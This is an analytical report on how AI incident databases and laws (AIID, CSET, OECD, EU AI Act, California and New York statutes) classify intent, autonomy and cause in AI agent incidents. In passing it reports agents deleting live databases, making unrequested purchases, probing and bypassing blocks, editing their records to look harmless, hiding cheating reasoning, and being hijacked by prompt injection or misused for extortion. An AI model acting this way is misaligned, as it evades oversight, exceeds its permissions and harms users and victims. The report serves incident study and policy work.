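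An investigation of the Hugging Face hack, in which about 1,200 agents took part, shows roughly how much effort it takes to study an agent's aims properly. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe working at OpenAI's offices over six days, relying on transcripts that the company supplied. METR (2026), the AI evaluation organisation where two of the three work, reports that OpenAI provided a more complete set in mid-August because the earlier material had gaps. Few people will make this much effort for smaller incidents, such as a deleted database or thirteen failed requests.

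Even complete records need careful interpretation. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour, so harmless-looking reasoning doesn't prove that a model's aim was harmless. Agents can also alter the evidence. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, discussed by the law firm Lowenstein, an agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. The firm recommends considering independent logs that the agent cannot change.

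### Can an agent's act be intentional?

Even if the logs left no doubt about what happened in the archives case and showed that the agent composed the payloads to get past the search page, people would still disagree about whether to call the attack intentional.

The argument for calling an agent's action "intentional" is that the word describes behaviour. The MIT definition requires a goal and an expected outcome, and doesn't mention consciousness, malice or blame. Record 1028, summarised on the AI Incident Database's *Agentic AI system* page, is a small and fairly clear example. A user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to compare grocery prices, and it reportedly bought $31.43 worth of groceries. The user didn't want a purchase, but an agent doesn't complete a checkout by accident.

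The distinction also has practical value. Separating live data from test data should prevent another deletion like the one at Replit, whatever the agent was doing at the time. An agent that looks for a way around a block, as the one on the Medicare site reportedly did, is much harder to contain, so the developer also has to change how the agent responds to being blocked. Someone planning defences would want to know which kind of failure is becoming more common.

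However, readers may take "intentional" to mean more than the definition says. Someone who reads that an agent intentionally hacked a company may blame the agent and overlook the people who ran it. BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, points out that OpenAI had left the agents in the Hugging Face hack unsecured. The press coverage of Replit supports this worry, since a headline about a lying agent draws attention away from the company that let it access live data.

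Reports can also use mental terms that the evidence doesn't support. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes a similar loss to the agent's "autonomous decision". The speed of the deletion suggests that nobody approved it while it was happening, which is relevant to autonomy but doesn't show what the agent was trying to achieve.

But avoiding "intentional" would not get rid of mental language. Ezell and colleagues describe ordinary failures as errors of understanding and decision-making, and it is hard to describe them briefly in any other way. A coder could also call an agent's act intentional without excusing the company that deployed it, although a newspaper reader may think the label does excuse the company. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic for technology policy, argues that an AI agent is not legally an agent, and that its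 human owner isn't making the decisions. It adds that organisations are still bound by what their systems do, citing a case that Air Canada lost over its chatbot's advice.

The UK's AI Security Institute instead used a term based on permission. In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, it found 19 instances of "unsanctioned" action on the live internet across 122 attempts (quoted in Willison, 2026). A coder can check whether an act was unsanctioned from the agent's instructions and permissions, without inferring its aims. But the term is too broad. It covers both the deletion at Replit and the payloads sent to the archives, so it doesn't distinguish a blunder from a search for a way in.

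If a coder can record only one value for the archives case, "unintentional" is the safer choice, provided that nobody asked for the probing. Labeling the case "AI" and "intentional" would group a clumsy search for divorce records with systems that pursue their own goals against people's wishes, and readers of the totals could not tell them apart. The drawback is that record 1731 would then have the same two labels as record 1152, even though Replit's agent may have just mistaken a live database for a test copy.

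## Separate fields for role, intent, autonomy and failure in the AI Incident Database

The archives case is hard to code partly because the MIT scheme allows only one value each for cause and intent. The AI Incident Database (AIID) also has fields that don't require choosing between "human" and "AI". Its editors name the people, organisations and systems involved in every incident, and outside teams have coded some records for intent, autonomy and technical failure.

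### Developers, deployers, harmed parties and systems

Every record in the AI Incident Database has four role fields, for developers, deployers, harmed parties and implicated systems, and each field can hold several entries. The editors could therefore name both the criminal and the agent on record 1201, which includes the 2025 extortion campaign, without deciding which was the main cause.

This makes the role fields useful for finding delegated harm. A researcher could search for hostile deployers on records tagged "AI agent systems" and ignore the entity label. That search would find both 2025 campaigns. It would also find the Cline record, which lists "threat actors" among its deployers even though the agent belonged to the victim, so the researcher would still have to read the results.

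The deployer field in the AI Incident Database doesn't show what the deployer intended. The database lists "chatbot users" as deployers on both record 1687 and record 1846. In the first, a weapons cell in northern Yemen reportedly used Claude Code to develop missile guidance software. In the second, credentials that Claude Code had saved reportedly turned up in public code repositories.

The AIID's "Deployer" field also combines deployers and users, two roles that other researchers keep separate. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the example of an insurance company that offers its customers a chatbot built by OpenAI. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer and the customers are the users. In the AIID, a customer who used the chatbot for fraud could appear in the same field as the insurer.

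The database's pages can also suggest connections that don't exist. Claude Code's page lists religious institutions and the government of North Korea as related entities because they all appear in record 1201. Atherton and McGregor warn against inferring ownership, partnership or control from such links. They also tell editors to leave out a role that the sources don't support, so an empty deployer field doesn't mean the system had no deployer.

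Their guide suggests looking at an incident as misuse, as failure or as a security problem. An incident can be more than one of these. The Cline case was a security problem because an outsider exploited an agent with unsafe permissions, and it was arguably misuse as well. The three categories would work well as a field that allows more than one choice, but the guide offers them only as an aid to analysis.

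### Intent in CSET's first edition

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has produced two coding schemes for the database. It created the first in 2021 and applied it to 100 records, according to *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023). The definitions and counts below for the "probable level of intent" come from the database's *CSETv0* page.

| Level | When coders choose it | Records |
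|---|---|---|
| Deliberate or expected | The system almost certainly acted more or less as at least one party responsible for it expected | 4 |
| Accident | The harm almost certainly arose because the system acted in an unexpected way | 72 |
| Unclear | The evidence is contradictory or too thin | 24 |

Under this rule, the expectations that count are those of a responsible party, meaning someone with operational control over the system or the people running it. The MIT definition doesn't specify whose expectations count. The agent's own goal is irrelevant. The probing of Canada's archives would therefore be an accident if nobody asked for it, and two coders who agreed on the facts should reach the same answer.

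Coders would still disagree about the Cline case. The stranger who planted the commands expected Cline's agent to run them, but Cline did not. If planting them counts as operational control, one responsible party expected the result and the label is "deliberate or expected". Otherwise the label is "accident". But the disagreement would be about who controlled the agent, and logs can help settle that.

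Another weakness of the rule is that it depends on whether the system behaved as expected, not on whether anybody wanted the harm. Hoffmann describes scheduling software at Starbucks that matched staff to predicted customer numbers and left workers with unstable hours and incomes. The software did roughly what the company wanted, so the first edition's wording points to "deliberate or expected", but Hoffmann classifies the harm as unintentional because Starbucks probably didn't set out to cause its staff hardship. So even the four "deliberate or expected" records may not all involve malice.

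CSET's coders chose "unclear" for 24% of their records, whereas the automated system that labels the MIT data assigned "other" for intent in about 1%. The two sets contain different incidents, so some of the gap may reflect real differences between them. But the gap supports the suspicion that the system assigns a definite intent label when a careful person would not.

The first edition also has separate fields for autonomy and for what went wrong inside the system. Coders rated autonomy as high in 31 records, medium in 36, low in 14 and unclear in 10. For the type of failure they could choose more than one answer:

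- **Specification** (45 records): the system's behaviour didn't match what its designer or operator really intended.
- **Robustness** (35): the system became unsafe because of its surroundings or the inputs it received.
- **Assurance** (16): nobody could adequately monitor or control it while it was running.

Another 22 records have "unknown" here.

### Intent and autonomy in the second edition

CSET developed its second scheme and applied it to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. Paeth and colleagues found only 214 coded records in the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2024, so some of the codings may not have been published by then. According to the AIID's *CSETv1 Charts* page, two annotators separately classified each incident. Other people then reviewed the work, and CSET checked a random selection before publication.

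The coding form, on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, divides cause into several questions. Three of them matter most here:

1. Can the technology be directly and clearly linked to the adverse outcome? The answer is yes, no or maybe.
2. Was the AI "intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm"?
3. How autonomous was the system? At level 1 it operates with no human overseeing it at the time. At level 2 a person watches and can override it in real time. At level 3 it only supplies information, and a person decides whether to act on it.

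The numbers run the opposite way from what most people would guess, because level 1 is the most autonomous.

Separate questions can distinguish cases that the MIT entity label may group together. The technology is linked to the harm in a deepfake scam, the extortion campaign and the database deletion at Replit. Somebody deployed it to do harm in the scam and the extortion campaign, but not at Replit. The scam and the extortion campaign differ in autonomy, because a person decides what to do with the finished deepfake video (level 3), while the agent in the extortion campaign broke into networks itself (level 1 or 2).

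Whether the Claude Code extortion case counts as intended harm depends on how coders read the intent question, which is worded inconsistently. The question covers systems "developed or deployed" to do harm, but the definition beneath it covers only whether the system "was designed to do harm". Anthropic didn't design Claude Code for extortion, but the criminal deployed it for that, so a coder who follows the question answers yes and one who follows the definition answers no. Most misuse of general-purpose AI would raise the same problem, unless CSET's longer annotation guide specifies which wording to follow.

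The fields have a bigger gap for hijacked agents. Cline neither built nor deployed its agent to cause harm, so the natural answer to the intent question is no. That would be the same answer as for the Replit deletion, and the field would not record the outsider's intent.

The autonomy levels can also be misread, because level 3 is labeled "human-in-the-loop" on the charts page and Anthropic used almost the same phrase for the people in the extortion campaign. The agent in that campaign did far more than supply information, so level 3 would be wrong. The choice between levels 1 and 2 depends on whether the criminal was watching the agent and could step in, which Anthropic's account doesn't establish.

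### How far CSET's coders disagreed

Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms, such as distress or discrimination, than about tangible ones, such as injuries. In one incident, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, and others would say it caused the referee or the fans real distress.

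Paeth and colleagues attribute part of the remaining variation to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. They don't publish a rate of agreement, so it's hard to know whether the intent and autonomy codings are more reliable than the MIT labels. The AI Incident Database keeps individual annotators' codings as separate sets, with pages such as *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. Comparing these sets would probably show how often two trained people agreed on intent before anyone reconciled their answers.

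### Whose intent: CSET's later scheme

Hoffmann's 2025 report for CSET revised the treatment of intent. It sorts incidents by six "mechanisms", three of them intentional:

- **Harm by design:** the developer built the system to do harm, and its users generally want the same thing.
- **Misuse:** the user wants the harm and the developer does not.
- **Attacks on AI systems:** an attacker wants the harm, and neither the developer nor the deployer does.

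The three unintentional mechanisms are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a working system does damage because it doesn't suit its setting. The Starbucks software is an example of integration harm.

The six mechanisms are a clear improvement for classifying hijacked agents. The Cline case is labeled an attack on an AI system, which makes it much harder to mistake Cline for the attacker. Because an incident can have several mechanisms, a coder can also add a failure of human oversight for the permissions and the ignored warning. However, the mechanisms don't measure autonomy, so the extortion campaign and a simple deepfake scam could both be labeled only as misuse.

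Hoffmann tested the scheme on a random sample of 200 AIID records. AI failure applied to 89. In another 48, Hoffmann could tell that the harm was intentional but not whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or built one to cause harm. That uncertainty matters for choosing a remedy, because the problem lies with the user in the first case and the developer in the second. It matters much less for counting human intent, because someone intended the harm either way.

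Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum with negligence and recklessness in the middle. Some of these middle cases could be either harm by design or integration harm, and Hoffmann assumes they were unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. This is fair to companies whose motives are unknown, but it will tend to lower the share of incidents classified as intentional.

### Known and potential failures

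In the Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme (GMF), annotators record what a system was for, what technology it used and which technical failure led to the harm. They mark each answer as "known" or "potential", and save the passage they relied on and their reasons. Other experts can later upgrade or downgrade an answer.

These marks would help in classifying the Replit deletion. A coder could mark the agent's access to live data as a known cause, since Replit's chief executive acknowledged the problem. The coder would list as only a potential cause the theory that the text given to the model no longer included the code freeze, until somebody produced the logs. The published MIT labels don't separate known causes from potential ones.

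GMF is less suited to deliberate harm. Paeth and colleagues point out that many incidents, including malicious deepfakes, involve no technical failure, and they suggest that GMF need not be applied to them. Extortion carried out by an AI agent is a borderline case. The agent worked well for the criminal, but from Anthropic's point of view its safeguards failed. The "goal" is also ambiguous, because it could be the programming help Anthropic offered or the blackmail the criminal wanted.

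### The extortion campaign in six schemes

The table covers only the extortion campaign, not the two other schemes in record 1201. The role fields and the MIT labels come from the record. No other taxonomy has been applied to it, so the remaining rows show what the published definitions would support.

| Scheme | Who or what is named | Intent | Autonomy | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID role fields | Developer: Anthropic. Deployer: cybercriminals. System: Claude Code | No field | No level, but the tag "AI agent systems" | No field |
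| CSET, first edition | Responsible party: the criminal, and arguably Anthropic | Deliberate or expected | High or medium | Specification, if the coder uses Anthropic's intentions |
| CSET, second edition | The AI is clearly linked to the harm | Yes if "deployed" counts; no if only "designed" does | Level 1 or 2 | No field |
| CSET mechanisms (2025) | The user, as the party who wanted the harm | Intentional | No field | Misuse, plus an attack on the AI if the cover story counts as one |
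| GMF | A language model (known) | No field | No field | Weak safeguards (potential) |
| MIT | Human | Intentional | No field | No field |

The schemes mostly classify the harm as intentional, and the one exception comes from the second edition's wording. They differ much more in what they leave out. Only the two CSET editions include a level for autonomy. The role fields name Anthropic, but the MIT labels don't show that a developer was involved.

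A researcher could describe delegated harm quite well by combining the AIID's role fields, the MIT intent label and CSET's autonomy level. But CSET stopped coding incidents 14 months before Anthropic disclosed the campaign, so its autonomy field, the most useful of any scheme's, was never applied to the incidents where it would have helped most.

### Many taxonomies, partial coverage

The AIID hosts several taxonomies because its founders assumed that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues largely defend this approach. They argue that conflicting legal definitions cause trouble because a definition determines who has to report what, but that a database can use several taxonomies at once because they answer different questions.

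That argument is convincing for GMF and CSET, since an engineer looking for technical faults and a policy analyst counting harms need different categories, but less so when two people answer the same question differently. If one coder writes "intentional" for the archives case and another writes "unintentional", readers need to see both answers on the same record, with the reasons. Hosting more taxonomies doesn't let readers compare answers this way unless the taxonomies' contributors code the same incidents.

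The CSET and GMF classifications each cover only part of the AI Incident Database (AIID). In 2024, CSET's covered 214 records, at most 29% of the database at the time, and GMF's covered 188, at most 25%. By June 2026 the AIID had 1,505 records, so CSET's higher figure of nearly 300 would be about a fifth. The records in the second edition weren't randomly selected, according to Hoffmann, so their shares can't be generalized to the rest of the database.

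The database's intent labels are hard to compare over time. CSET's first edition classed 4% of its records as "deliberate or expected", while 42% are "intentional" in the MIT labels of July 2026. But 24 of CSET's 100 records were unclear, so the earlier share could be anywhere from 4% to 28%. The two sets of labels also cover different incidents and use different rules for intent, and a machine assigned the later set. Deliberate harm has probably become a larger share of the database, given the spread of deepfake fraud, but the tenfold difference between these figures doesn't reliably measure the increase.

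Categories also go out of date as the technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a list of AI methods that was written before today's language models and would now put most incidents under "other". CSET's second edition has a question about whether an AI was interacting with another AI, with a note that this "happens very rarely", but the 2025 espionage campaign ran on several instances of Claude working together. Revising the categories fixes such problems, but new records can then no longer be compared with earlier ones.

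Every record has the role fields, so they avoid the coverage problem, but they aren't a stable measure either. The October 2026 version of the editors' guide expanded the vocabulary for AI agents, and editors who revise an old record for some other reason don't have to research its implicated systems. A yearly count of "AI agent systems" could therefore rise partly because newer records have more complete tags.

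Language models could fill some of the gaps. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker already uses one to classify the AIID's reports by 13 harm categories, ten of which are based on CSET's. A language model could also assign CSET's autonomy levels, but someone would first have to test the results on incidents involving agents.

Studying trends doesn't require full coverage, though. Hoffmann's 200 records were a random sample, so the 89 AI failures among them imply a share of about 45% for the whole database, plus or minus seven percentage points of sampling error. A similar sample from each year's incidents, all coded with the same rules, would allow a fairer comparison between years than any of the partial collections. The coding would require trained people, and 200 records a year is about a third more than the roughly 150 that CSET coded annually for its second edition.

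## Official reporting forms and incident laws

CSET's coders and the AIID's editors work mostly from published news. Official reports are a second source of records. A developer, a user or a victim fills in a form, sometimes because a law requires it. Under some of these laws, how a company classifies an incident's cause can decide whether it has to report the incident.

### The OECD's common form

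*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 questions that governments can use in mandatory or voluntary schemes. Submitters must answer seven of them, including one about cause, in which they state how the AI system relates to the incident. They can choose several answers and explain each one.

| Answer | Type of link | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
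| Direct cause | Direct | The system is the primary reason for the incident, because of a malfunction or an erroneous output |
| Contributing factor | Direct | The system played a supportive or secondary role |
| Failure to act | Direct | The system missed a problem it should have handled |
| Overreliance and intentional misuse | Indirect | A user trusted the system too much, or somebody used it maliciously |
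| Human error | Indirect | A developer, operator or user made a mistake |
| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | Indirect | The system worked as intended but broke the law |

There is also an "other" option. This suits delegated harm much better than the MIT entity label, because nobody has to choose between the human and the AI.

Even so, none of the answers fully describes the 2025 espionage campaign. "Intentional misuse" clearly applies. "Direct cause" requires a malfunction or an erroneous output, so working attack code doesn't qualify, although a submitter could argue that Claude's safeguards malfunctioned when the spies' cover story worked. "Contributing factor" understates the role of an agent that did most of the hacking. The form has no answer for a system that works properly and carries out most of somebody's harmful plan. The most accurate entry would probably be "intentional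 misuse" plus "contributing factor", with a sentence on the agent's share of the work.

Submitters could also record that share under autonomy, an optional question with four levels. These range from "no-action autonomy", where the system only supports a human, to "high-action autonomy", where the human is out of the loop. Submitters choose the system's "maximum" level. The spies approved the main steps, which suggests a low or medium level, but the agent worked for hours between approvals, which suggests a high one. If "maximum" refers to the incident, the higher level fits better. It could also refer to what the system can do in general, and then readers would learn little about this attack from the answer.

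The table shows how a submitter might reasonably enter three of the cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Answers on cause | Optional box for wrongful use |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Intentional misuse; contributing factor | Ticked |
| Replit deletion | Direct cause; human error, for the access Replit gave the agent | Not ticked |
| Cline hijacking | Intentional misuse; contributing factor; human error, for the unsafe setup | Ticked |

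The combinations separate the Replit deletion from the two attacks. They separate the attacks from each other less well, because "intentional misuse" doesn't show whether the agent's own user or an outsider misused it. The form has a question about the organisations that developed or deployed the system but none about who misused it, so the attacker would appear only in the written description. Overreliance and intentional misuse also share one answer, so unless somebody read the explanations, a count of that answer would include both state-backed spies and a doctor who accepted a wrong suggestion from a diagnostic tool.

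### The espionage campaign in the OECD's monitor

The OECD also runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news articles and adds AI-generated summaries and labels. Its entry on the campaign, OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), labels it an "AI incident" on the grounds that hackers misused Claude "to carry out cyber operations autonomously" and that this misuse "directly led to harm". The OECD warns readers not to treat the site's contents as its official view.

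The explanation describes delegated harm well because it mentions both the people's misuse and the system's autonomy. But it describes the link between the AI system and the harm as direct, whereas the OECD's form classifies intentional misuse as indirect. This doesn't change the label, which depends on whether harm occurred, because the OECD's definition of an incident covers both direct and indirect links. The difference would matter to a researcher who used these explanations to count "direct" AI harms.

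The monitor also gives an explanation of its label for each article, and these explanations don't always agree. The one for a Korean newspaper's story attributes the attacks partly to a "malfunction (hallucinations)", although Claude's invented results made the spies' work harder. Another describes the group as having infiltrated about 30 organisations, but Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of break-ins. Three of the grouped articles are about how Anthropic measures political bias in Claude and have nothing to do with the attack. The entry lists the system's task as "content generation", which poorly describes an agent that broke into networks, and gives no autonomy level.

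### The EU's definition

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by its result. An incident or malfunction of an AI system qualifies if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

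None of the four depends on whether a human or an AI caused the harm, or on whether anybody intended it.

The Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Providers must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and disruption of infrastructure. Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A cyberattack run through a coding agent would normally come under Article 55, because a coding agent isn't usually a high-risk system.

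The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) starts with a but-for test of causation much like the AIID's. It then limits causation to cases where people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a "reasonably foreseeable" way, and excludes harm due to "wrong, unexpected use". The draft also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, so an agent writing working attack code for a spy may not be an incident unless refusing such requests counts as part of its planned performance.

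These limits come from a draft that explicitly excludes general-purpose models, not from the Act's definition, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published a final version by December 2026. A developer might still cite them to argue that it need not report misuse under Article 55, but that argument would be weak for this kind of attack. Anthropic disclosed two such campaigns in 2025, so no developer can now call them unforeseeable.

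A more practical problem is that the EU AI Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the reporting duty applies, as Euractiv notes in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents reportable under the Act, and OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office. OpenAI filed no formal report on a later security incident known as "RubyGems", as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in the Euractiv article.

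The Commission has only recently been able to press companies on this. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but enforcement began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU.

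### California's and New York's definitions

California's SB 53 is much narrower. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must alert the police or another suitable agency within 24 hours. In the statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), four kinds of event count:

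1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

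Loss of control and catastrophic risk are therefore separate grounds. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

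That last condition concerns autonomy and doesn't require any intent on the model's part. It doesn't exclude attacks that a person ordered, but it does seem to exclude attacks that a person supervised closely. The statute doesn't define "meaningful" or "loss of control", so the boundary is open to interpretation.

On one reading, any human's supervision counts, including the attacker's. The wording supports this because it refers to "human" oversight, not oversight by the developer or an authorised user. On the other, only supervision meant to prevent harm counts, so a criminal who approves each break-in provides none. This reading has some support in the findings, where the legislature mentions catastrophic risks from "malicious uses" as well as malfunctions and gives AI-enabled hacking as an example. The first reading is closer to the clause's ordinary meaning. If lawmakers had wanted to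 cover every AI-assisted cyberattack, they could have left out the words about oversight, as they did for weapons help.

New York now uses the same definitions as California. Its original RAISE Act set thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that closely follows California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The two states define catastrophic risk identically (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

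The main difference is timing. New York gives developers 72 hours to report, and that period can start as soon as they know enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A developer may then know little about how closely the attacker was supervising the agent, because much of that evidence is on the attacker's computers.

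### One cyberattack under each rule

Suppose the espionage campaign happened again in January 2027, when New York's law will be in force, and the attackers used a model that all the laws cover. The answers below are interpretations of how the texts apply to the facts Anthropic published. No authority has ruled on the case.

| Rule | Is a report due? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | No, but anyone may submit one where a scheme uses it | The framework creates no duty of its own |
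| EU, Article 73 | Probably not | A coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system |
| EU, Article 55 | Possibly | The theft may have infringed fundamental-rights obligations or seriously harmed property |
| California | No | No known death or injury, and no sign of $1 billion in losses |
| New York | No | Same definition as California |

It is unclear whether EU law requires a report, because the attackers copied data without destroying it. Under the Commission's draft guidance, property damage is serious when the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and a copied database still works. The fundamental-rights ground fits better if the attackers took many people's personal records. But that ground covers infringements of legal obligations, and lawyers could disagree about whose obligation a break-in infringes. The 2025 extortion campaign would be a stronger case for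 reporting, because its victims included healthcare providers and the criminal threatened to publish personal data.

Neither campaign comes close to California's $1 billion threshold. If all 17 victims of the extortion campaign had paid $500,000, the ransoms would have totalled $8.5 million, less than 1% of that amount. A few demands were higher and there were costs besides ransoms, but the total would have to be more than a hundred times larger to reach the threshold. The $1 billion must also arise from "a single incident", so a developer would have to decide whether 17 break-ins count as one, much as the AIID's editors do.

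Now suppose the attack wiped its victims' systems and caused $2 billion in damage, but injured nobody. The harm would be serious enough for all of the laws, so whether each one applies would depend on how much the attacker supervised the AI.

| What the person did | EU, Article 55 | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every break-in | Due | Probably not due |
| Set the goal and left the agent alone | Due | Due |
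| Never asked for an attack and wasn't watching | Due | Due |

In the two states, a developer might not have to report an attack if the attacker supervised the AI, even though the damage is the same. An attack that a person fully delegated would count the same as one nobody wanted. Official totals based on this definition would leave out some of the worst supervised misuse, and readers could easily take the remaining incidents as evidence that AI systems were acting on their own. A cautious developer would report all three versions, but the law would clearly require this only if the second reading of the oversight clause prevailed.

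The Hugging Face hack is another incident that may fall outside California's reporting rules. The state's loss-of-control ground would not apply because the hack killed and injured nobody, though many people would call it a loss of control. OpenAI would have had to report the hack only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls and the other conditions of the fourth ground were met. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) use the hack to argue for better information-sharing requirements.

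### What the reports will contain

Even a required report may add little to the statistics on cause. California requires a reporting channel for four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Morrison Foerster lists the same four for New York. Neither list has a separate item for intent, autonomy or who directed the system, although a developer relying on the oversight clause would presumably have to mention supervision when explaining why the event qualifies.

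Researchers won't see most of these reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information each year. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. The paper found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

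The OECD's question, with its multiple answers, is probably the best prospect for better official data on cause. The Commission wants its approach to high-risk systems to align with the OECD framework, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). But most of the attacks in this comparison would come under Article 55, which has its own template. That template follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of SB 53's definitions by January 2027, but its review covers which models and developers the law applies to, not what counts as an incident.

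## The Agent Incident Registry

Most official incident reports will not be public, and few of the forms have a field for who directed the AI system. The Agent Incident Registry, a public catalogue of incidents involving AI agents, records cause in more detail. Kumar and colleagues created it to compare real failures with the tests that researchers run on agents. It held 487 records when they froze it for analysis on 5 September 2026.

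The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. It found 602 candidates, of which 115 were duplicates. Each remaining record has at least one source that the team retrieved and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. The team set aside another 52 leads because it couldn't retrieve a source for them.

A record has to involve something specific to agents, such as the use of tools or delegated authority. This rule leaves out deepfakes, which probably account for much of the deliberate harm in the AI Incident Database (AIID), so the shares in the two collections aren't comparable. The registry includes self-driving vehicles, which greatly affect some of its totals.

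### Separate fields for separate questions

Each record has exactly one causal role:

- **Agent acted** (380 records, 78%): the agent took the consequential step itself.
- **AI as target** (69 records, 14%): the AI system was the thing under attack or exposed.
- **Human acted on output** (36 records, 7%): a person took the step after relying on what the system had produced, as when a lawyer files invented court rulings.
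- **Elicitation only** (2 records, under 1%): somebody got a response out of the system, and the source describes nothing further.

This is still single-label coding, but the label covers much less than the MIT entity label. It shows who carried out the step, regardless of who wanted the result. If an agent opens a link hidden in an email without its user clicking anything, the agent counts as the actor because no human chose to open the link.

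Four other fields cover the rest.

| Field | Values | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Assistant; approval-gated copilot; semi-autonomous; fully autonomous | The highest level of independent action in the event, whatever the product's marketing promises |
| Trigger | Eight families, including misuse, direct and indirect prompt injection, and autonomous action without an adversary | What set the event off |
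| Disclosure route | In the wild; safety failure; responsible disclosure; research demonstration | How the event became public |
| Realized harm | Yes or no | Yes only if a real party suffered the consequence |

The Replit deletion counts as semi-autonomous because the agent was working on a task its user had given it but issued several destructive commands without approval for each. A bot that kept choosing and publishing text with no human check counts as fully autonomous. These labels describe the incident, which avoids the ambiguity in the OECD's form, where "maximum" autonomy could describe either the incident or the product.

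The four values for disclosure route can overlap. One of them, "safety failure", means that no adversary supplied the trigger, so it describes the cause of an incident, not how it was disclosed. If a researcher finds an agent deleting files unprompted and reports it privately to the developer, two of the four values fit.

### Where delegated harm lands

The table applies the scheme to the three invented cases from the start. The values follow from the published definitions.

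| Field | Delegated harm (the fake insurer) | Unrequested harm (the clinic) | Hijacked agent (the invoice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal role | Agent acted | Agent acted | Agent acted |
| Autonomy | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Trigger | Misuse | Autonomous action without an adversary | Indirect prompt injection |
| Disclosure route | In the wild | Safety failure | In the wild |
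| Realized harm | Yes, once a victim pays | Yes | Yes |

Only the trigger distinguishes all three. The causal role is the same in each, so on its own it gives no more information about misuse than the entity label "AI" does.

Both 2025 campaigns belong in the first column, and "semi-autonomous" fits both. That label fits the spies' campaign better than "approval-gated copilot" because the rule is to code the highest level of independence in the event. The spies approved the main steps of their attacks, but their agent created a hidden account before anybody reviewed its work.

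The registry has no field for intent, so coders can record the probing of Canada's archives without deciding whether the agent meant to break in. If no person asked for the probing, they record an agent that acted without an adversary and caused no realized harm. The drawback is that the probing then has the same role and trigger as the Replit deletion.

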